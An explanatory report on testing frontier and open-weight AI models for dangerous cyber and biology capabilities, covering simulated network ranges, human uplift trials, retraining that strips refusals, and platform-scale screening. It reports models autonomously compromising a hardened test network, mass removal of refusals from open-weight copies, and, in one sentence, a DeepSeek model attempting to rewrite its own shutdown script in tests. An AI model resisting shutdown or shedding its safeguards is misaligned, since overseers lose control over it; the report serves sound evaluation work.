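GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 matter most to anyone who screens models for hosting. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make it open-weight within days. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps and completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten. But Kimi K3 did complete the attack once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

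One success in ten has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.3% to 45%, which includes the first Mythos version's 30%. The two institutions found a clearer gap on ExploitBench, where a model is given a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and must turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is full control over what the program runs, which the leading models reached in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 reached in none.

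The results for GLM-5.2 depend on the type of test. CAISI tested it on exploit-writing and capture-the-flag tasks, but not on a range, and judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI agreed about short tasks, but on ranges it found GLM-5.2 level only with the older Opus 4.5. On one range, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long operation. This matters because a person with some training could help a model past a single difficult step.

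### Zero Energy

AISI had expected weakly defended ranges to become too easy, so it built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on the hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. To succeed, a model had to recover a particular administrator's stored credential from the research part of the network. A program can check the credential as easily as a flag.

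*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies a success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

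Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168. At least half of its runs would therefore have failed under a 50-million-token limit. A first-pass screen at 2.5 million tokens provides almost no evidence of what such a model can do to a whole network.

The models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It helps less on a range with planted weaknesses, where a model can get further by recognising familiar flaws.

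### An ability that cost $100,000 to find

Even the largest of these budgets is small compared with the roughly $100,000 in usage costs behind a result in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures that future quantum computers couldn't forge. The attack effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, which was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

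The $7,800 example screen spends a thousandth of that amount on each task, far too little to rule out an ability at this price.

Besides money, an automatic test needs an answer that its makers already know, and nobody knew that HAWK had this weakness. Checking the result also took expertise in cryptography, so the work counts as in-depth assessment. A tester could instead have a model attack a method with a known weakness, but the model's training data might describe that weakness.

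HAWK is only one success, so it doesn't show how often such a search would work. Nobody had deployed the method, so the attack put no users at risk. But states and many criminal groups could afford $100,000, and a first-pass screen would not have detected the ability behind the attack. At most, the screen could have shown that the model was strong enough to justify a much more expensive search.

### Ranges without defenders

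Ranges can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, so a model can scan every machine noisily, try the same way in a hundred times and leave traces everywhere. Someone at a well-run company might notice this and block it.

Even modest defences could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, independently of the others, and always end the attack when they notice one. A model that would otherwise complete every step would succeed 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With a 10% chance of detection per step, it would succeed about 3% of the time. These detection rates are assumptions, and real defenders are often slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it could have finished overnight.

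Zero Energy only partly addresses this objection. Its machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. Help Net Security reports that AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration let the model reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

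The NCSC's deputy technology chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, wrote that the result isn't proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

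A separate set of tests suggests that models have improved least at stealth. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The lack of successful attacks on those targets doesn't necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, since a network with strong controls can still have a way in.

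RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests, partly because capture-the-flag tasks may be approaching saturation. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on progress another model had made in the same system. A tester who doesn't restore the system between runs could mistake these savings for greater skill.

Failure on an undefended range is still reassuring if the model had enough tokens. But the best models now succeed so often that these tests are mainly useful for clearing weaker models and tracking how far open-weight models lag behind.

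In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Automatic tests are better at showing whether a model can exploit flaws than whether it can find them. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, and "The Last Ones" contains flaws planted for the model to find.

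The HAWK attack and the Zero Energy results came after that review, and both involved weaknesses that nobody had planted. They weaken the claim that models only exploit what others have found. However, the HAWK attack took a researcher and $100,000, and the Zero Energy work was made easier by a misconfigured router. A more direct test would give the same unfamiliar software and the same budget to a model and to human experts with existing tools, then count the serious flaws each found.

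## Human trials in biology

Question sets measure only what a model knows, so testers use uplift trials to measure what people can do with the model that they couldn't do otherwise. In a randomised trial, the organisers randomly choose who gets the model and who has only the internet. Random assignment tends to spread talented and determined people evenly across the groups, so a difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the model.

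A model with a high score may still provide no uplift, for example if the user would have found the same answers with a search engine. A trial accounts for this because it measures only what people achieve.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a working laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, in which they worked without human guidance. Seventy-six had only the internet, while the other 77 could also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

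The five tasks were proxies for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The instructions gave goals but no methods, so participants had to find a protocol and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

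| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Before the trial, the team chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The model group did slightly worse, succeeding 0.79 times as often as the internet group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so different results from a few people could easily have reversed the order.

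If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the model group would have finished all three, based on multiplying the rates in the table. The actual figures were several times higher, so people who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the others (cell culture was also a prerequisite for virus production). The main result therefore depends on a few unusually capable novices and provides little evidence about whether models helped everyone else.

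To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The group with AI access also finished cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

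This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but it is weaker than it looks. The team planned the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. The results for the 21 steps also aren't independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

### What the trial could have detected

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when there is a real effect of a given size. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. A trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than the team expected, so there were few successes to compare between the groups.

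The team reports the trial's statistical power in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so its odds were 0.066 ÷ 0.934, or about 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 would double that to 0.14, equivalent to a success rate of 12.4%. At the observed base rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an effect of that size. It had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, equivalent to a success rate of 17.5%.

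If models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three. By a standard approximation, detecting it with 90% power would take around 440 people per group. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm, though a very large benefit is unlikely. Four of the 77 people in the model group succeeded, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval for that group at about 13%, far below the 40.4% that the team had planned for.

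The result also contradicted most forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
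| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. It is less clear whether they misjudged the models' relative effect, since all three ratios in the last column fall within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off, but their ratio almost matches the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence.

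Forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right because the trial had only nine successes.

### Novices at a screen

A trial with no laboratory work produced a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices problems from eight sets, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one computing or design task each, either with models or without.

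Novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, so it overstates the increase in accuracy.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

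Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Novices with models scored 25.3% on a set of molecular biology questions and 42.2% on LAB-Bench, while models alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%. Evidently, some novices received a correct answer and didn't use it, or never asked in a way that produced one. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, where novices with models outscored even the best model alone, although a few participants had found questions from that set online.

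On one virology design task, the model group did no better than the internet group, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the paper that the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, models help with such tasks mainly by finding the right source, which a determined person might manage without them. The team also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the result is only suggestive.

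### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

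On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have o1. Even if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had finished. A chemical test confirmed the protein in only three of the four samples from the o1 group and two of the three from the internet group. An expert helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups.

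The study is more useful for its observations. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final version, with o1, seemed to solve this, but participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should concentrate on how people and models interact instead of testing for significance. That makes sense for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding on safeguards still needs an estimate of the effect's size.

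### Trials by developers

Developers' own trials have mostly assessed written plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the six other developers it examined. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter protections.

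For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched to biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
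| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos group wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable, but no group's average was close to that, and even the best protocol had two failures. The biologists also added little or nothing to what the model could do alone, and Zhang and colleagues found the same with novices. Differences between the groups should be interpreted with caution. Users of Opus 4.5 appear to have done better than users of its successor, possibly because they had four days to fit in their 16 hours and the others had three.

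In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic called this an uplift trial but did not describe a comparison group that worked without the model, so the result shows how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, was much larger. It had 527 usable participants or teams across four kinds of weapon, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had no degree in the subject. Experts who didn't know which participants had used the model graded the written plans. They rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology plans written with its help, but Gupta and colleagues found no material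 uplift in biology.

Part of that trial compared people's first plans, made without the model, with revisions they made with it on a second day. The people who never got the model didn't return to revise theirs, so any improvement could have come from the extra time. This flaw would tend to exaggerate uplift, which makes the negative result in biology somewhat more convincing. But Amazon's threshold required an effect of at least 10% of the scale that appeared in both new plans and revisions, so a modest benefit could have fallen short of it.

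Anthropic's strongest evidence of uplift comes from exercises with a beneficial goal. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using models and asked each pair to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

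When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, in results published in September, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Neither exercise had a group without the model, and five or six pairs are too few to support a ranking. Still, both suggest that a model can replace much of the specialist knowledge that a trained biologist lacks, at least in written work. In a separate planning trial with Mythos 5, five teams of three tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical gaps.

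### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Zhang and colleagues' interval is equivalent to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold rise in accuracy from a baseline of 5%. The Active Site estimate for a typical task ranges from a 0.74- to a 2.62-fold change. These ranges barely overlap, so the effect is probably larger on screen than in the laboratory.

The usual explanation is hands-on skill, such as spotting unhealthy cells, which people learn by practice and by watching others. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But of the core tasks, novices did best at cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on such skill, and models also seemed to help most with that task.

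The models did worst on DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is intellectual. They often gave participants wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones, which a lack of manual skill can't explain. Despite their high benchmark scores, the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough at part of the task. Newer models may not have the same weakness.

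Poor use of the models also played some part. All participants had received four hours of training in using models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells is an obvious thing to show a model that can interpret one. It is unclear whether heavier use of the models helped people succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), and the amount of use doesn't measure how well people used them. Some participants in the on-screen trial had experience of testing models or writing prompts, which may partly explain the larger gains in that trial.

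The trial was also short for beginners, at eight weeks, and some tasks became available only later in the study. People with models were further along when time ran out, so a longer trial might have let them complete more tasks. On DNA assembly, however, the model group led at every step except the last, and extra time wouldn't help someone whose model kept recommending the wrong fragment.

The best-supported of these explanations are the models' errors and people's failure to spot or correct them. Both could change quickly. Hands-on skill will probably change more slowly, but the cell culture result suggests it is a smaller obstacle than many experts assumed.

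### Novices or experts?

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial shows that beginners can finish the work, people with some training may already have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees.

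A common reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt a mass killing, and that a country has 300 million people without biology training and 200,000 with doctorates in it. That gives 300 potential novice attackers and 0.2 expert ones. An expert attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risk. The gap could be that large for a task that almost no novice can complete, so the larger number of novices doesn't by itself show that they pose the greater risk.

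The better defence of the trial is that it provided a necessary baseline for what novices can do without AI. Before the trial, the virologists' median forecast for the internet group was 30% and the superforecasters' was 8%. People who disagree that much about the baseline can't agree on what a given amount of uplift would mean. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial and wrote the METR post about it, argues that a later finding of, say, 15 percentage points of uplift will be much easier to interpret now that this baseline exists.

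The critics are still right that the next trials should test experts from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues suggest that such experts may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, as the generalists in Anthropic's crop exercises seem to have done. Anthropic also observed that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Trained biologists working outside their speciality may therefore gain more than beginners or leading specialists. None of the trials described here tested such people in a laboratory.

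Experts would be harder to study than novices, because they differ from each other far more. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does two similar tasks in random order, one with the model and one without. Each expert's result with the model can then be compared with their own result without it.

### Two trials a year

Human trials are too slow for most releases. Righetti writes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that laboratory trials aren't viable for every release.

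Anthropic makes time for its shorter trials by running them on an earlier version of a model and using cheap automated tests to check that the released version has similar abilities. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the human result depend on the tests it is supposed to improve on. The groups also remain small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. It objected that this conclusion relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten.

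Righetti proposes running in-depth trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to validate the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. If models with higher benchmark scores also gave novices more help in the laboratory, a developer could trust the benchmark more between trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly recommend using large trials to find exactly where models help, then building automated tests of those points.

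This is the most practical way to connect a first-pass screen to what people can do, but a trial like Active Site's would need a separate group for each model. Its participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so it produced one combined result and can't show whether the model with the best benchmark score helped most. Splitting the same number of participants into more groups would further reduce the trial's statistical power.

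Sample size is a problem even when a trial tests only one model. A repeat of the trial with the same number of people would have a more than 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 15 percentage points. But the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expect much slower change. They predict that 7% of the model group would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% with 90% power would take about 700 people per group. Twice-yearly trials of the present size could therefore detect a sudden jump but would miss gradual growth, unless they relied on results from individual tasks and steps, where successes are more common.

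The results must also come out faster. Hong and colleagues published theirs almost six months after the last session. At that pace, results for a model released just after one trial began could take up to 14 months: six until the next trial starts, two for the laboratory work and six for the report. Righetti expects later trials to take less time, now that the organisers have learned how to run them.

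Righetti applies the proposal only to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. A company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards if a trial has worrying results, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards afterward, so it would need the trial result before release.

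## Retrained models and hosting platforms

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the model further, so an attacker may use a different version from the one the developer tested. Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to estimate what other people could turn it into. Hosting platforms face the same problem on a larger scale, because users upload thousands of altered copies.

### Refusals as a source of error

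A model can score low on a test because it refuses to answer, even if it has the ability being tested. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which the company released with open weights in August 2025. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the safety-trained version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained the model to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

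Testers therefore ask for a version that doesn't refuse, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. Careless retraining can make a model less capable, which also lowers its scores. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on general science questions, and found that they could bring refusals close to zero without losing ability. The extra version isn't always necessary. They used the ordinary version of OpenAI's o3, their main comparison model, for the cyber tasks because it refused only 0.7% of them.

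The error from screening the released version probably grows with model size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and one without them widens as models get larger.

Removing a model's refusals mainly uncovers abilities it already has, while training it on biology or hacking can add new ones. A first-pass screen can check for existing abilities at little extra cost by running the same tests on a version of the model with its refusals removed. Training a model to be as dangerous as possible belongs in an in-depth assessment.

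### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues did both. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to perform as well as it could in biology and in cybersecurity.

On OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On the same tests, it generally scored higher than each of three rival open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On four SecureBio question sets, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time.

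Extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The retrained model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its improvement on harder, professional-level ones was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model solved any of the five cyber ranges without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

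OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. The company had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, and people could already download models nearly as good at biology. The results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI retrained only its own model, and retraining might have improved the others too. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and the retrained gpt-oss did no worse than o3 on SecureBio's tests.

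The study may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. The training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the team didn't try to restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Strictly, a retraining test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, as any elicitation does, though Tse and colleagues describe such tests as giving a tighter upper bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls retraining tests necessary for assessing the worst case, but says it remains unclear how to estimate that case rigorously.

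In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that shifts with each release, relied on its own framework and decided without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The shifting baseline is the more serious problem, because if a release is acceptable whenever it is about as dangerous as the last one, small increases can add up to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

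Developers can't rely on the 2025 cyber result, because extra training on hacking might now help more. It didn't help a model that lacked the general skills to work through a long task, but open-weight models have since improved so much that one has completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

### Open-weight developers in 2026

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found that only OpenAI's reported tests on deliberately altered versions. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety test results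 for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American developer Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes a retraining test of its Inkling models. The company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its biological, chemical and cyber tests. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, one of them for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

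This test appears narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines says it trained the models to comply, but doesn't describe training them to be better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the result was. Its baseline was also higher, because by July 2026 people could already download much stronger models such as GLM-5.2. A model could therefore be far more capable than gpt-oss without adding to the risk from existing ones.

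Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, the company first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether those evaluations included retraining the model, although their framework calls such tests necessary. The framework allows unrestricted release of weights only if the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously retrained versions. It recommends restricted or gradual access for a middle category of risk, and suspending release for any higher risk.

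On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek adopted a similar principle. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now requires separate approvals for running a model as an online service and for publishing its weights. Inc. Russia describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
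|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay the release, switch to another version or limit some of the model's abilities. A more capable open-weight release from any company still raises the L1 standard, the level below which DeepSeek needs only its standard checks.

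Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will test models it is considering releasing for download with the online service's protections turned off. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. But turning off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so testing without them is weaker than testing a retrained model.

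Some developers try to remove the dangerous ability itself. The Singapore Consensus cites a study in which filtering hazardous biology out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did. OpenAI tried a milder version, filtering out harmful material and roughly halving several biology datasets, but this had no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology scores. The AI company Scale reports that knowledge filtered out of the training data can persist in open biology models, where users can recover it. Filtering is promising, but developers that rely on it still have to test whether further training brings the ability back.

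### Thousands of altered copies

By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the maker of one tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

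Casper and colleagues explain why a platform would struggle to test such a collection. It is huge, and users may add thousands of models a day. The models' designs also vary, so no single set-up will run them all. Retraining each model before testing it would take far more computing than asking it questions, and a single retraining run wouldn't be conclusive because the result can depend heavily on the training data and settings. Hugging Face already has trouble finding and removing models that break its content rules.

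A platform could avoid much of this work by testing one model per family instead of every copy. If someone has only removed the refusals from a model, the copy should have roughly the same abilities as the original, so one test of a refusal-free version of the original would cover all such copies. Suppose 10,000 copies descend from 100 originals. Running the $7,800 cyber screen once per original would cost $780,000, compared with $78 million for every copy.

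This approach fails for copies that users have trained to be better at something dangerous, and a platform can't easily tell which those are. Uploaders may not describe their changes honestly. Software can sometimes infer which model a copy came from, but Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this across a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. The methods also work poorly on copies that combine several originals. So a platform would still need a cheap way to test models whose history it can't trust.

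### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, evaluators run a cheap test on every model and an expensive one only on models that score above a set threshold. Hugging Face describes a version for ordinary benchmarks, called Flash-HELM, which runs small tests first and then uses most of the computing on the highest-scoring models.

Question sets suit the first stage because testers can often drop most of the questions. Most are too easy or too hard to distinguish the models being compared, or they distinguish them in the same way as other questions. Researchers have cut one general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%, and another collection from 29,000 examples to 180. These reductions, of 140-fold and about 160-fold, are within the 100- to 200-fold range that Hugging Face gives for fixed-question tests.

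Testers can shrink agent tests only 2- to 3.5-fold. Each task takes many steps, most of which can't be dropped without changing the task, and results can vary between runs. Agent tests also have fewer tasks to remove. The $7,800 screen has 78, so a 100-fold cut would leave less than one. A 3.5-fold cut would leave about 22 tasks and lower the price to roughly $2,200 per model, which is still $22 million for 10,000 models.

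These reductions preserve the order of the models better than their exact scores. The order is enough for a platform that can run 500 follow-up tests and wants to send on the 500 highest-scoring models. To rule out danger, though, the platform needs to know whether a model's true score is below the trigger. If a model answers 60 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Carefully chosen questions can reduce this margin, but testers usually choose them using results from existing models, and a copy trained for an unusual purpose may not follow the same pattern.

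### Ten dangerous models among 10,000

The figures here are assumed, except the $7,800 price of the follow-up screen, which comes from the earlier worked example. A platform holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its first test costs $10 per model, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each flagged model is then given the follow-up screen.

The first test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The total cost is:

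(10,000 × $10) + (509 × $7,800) ≈ $4.1 million

Running the full screen on every model would cost $78 million, so the first test saves about 95% of that. But only 9 of the 509 flagged models, or 1.8%, are dangerous. A platform that removed every flagged model without a follow-up would remove about 55 harmless models for each dangerous one.

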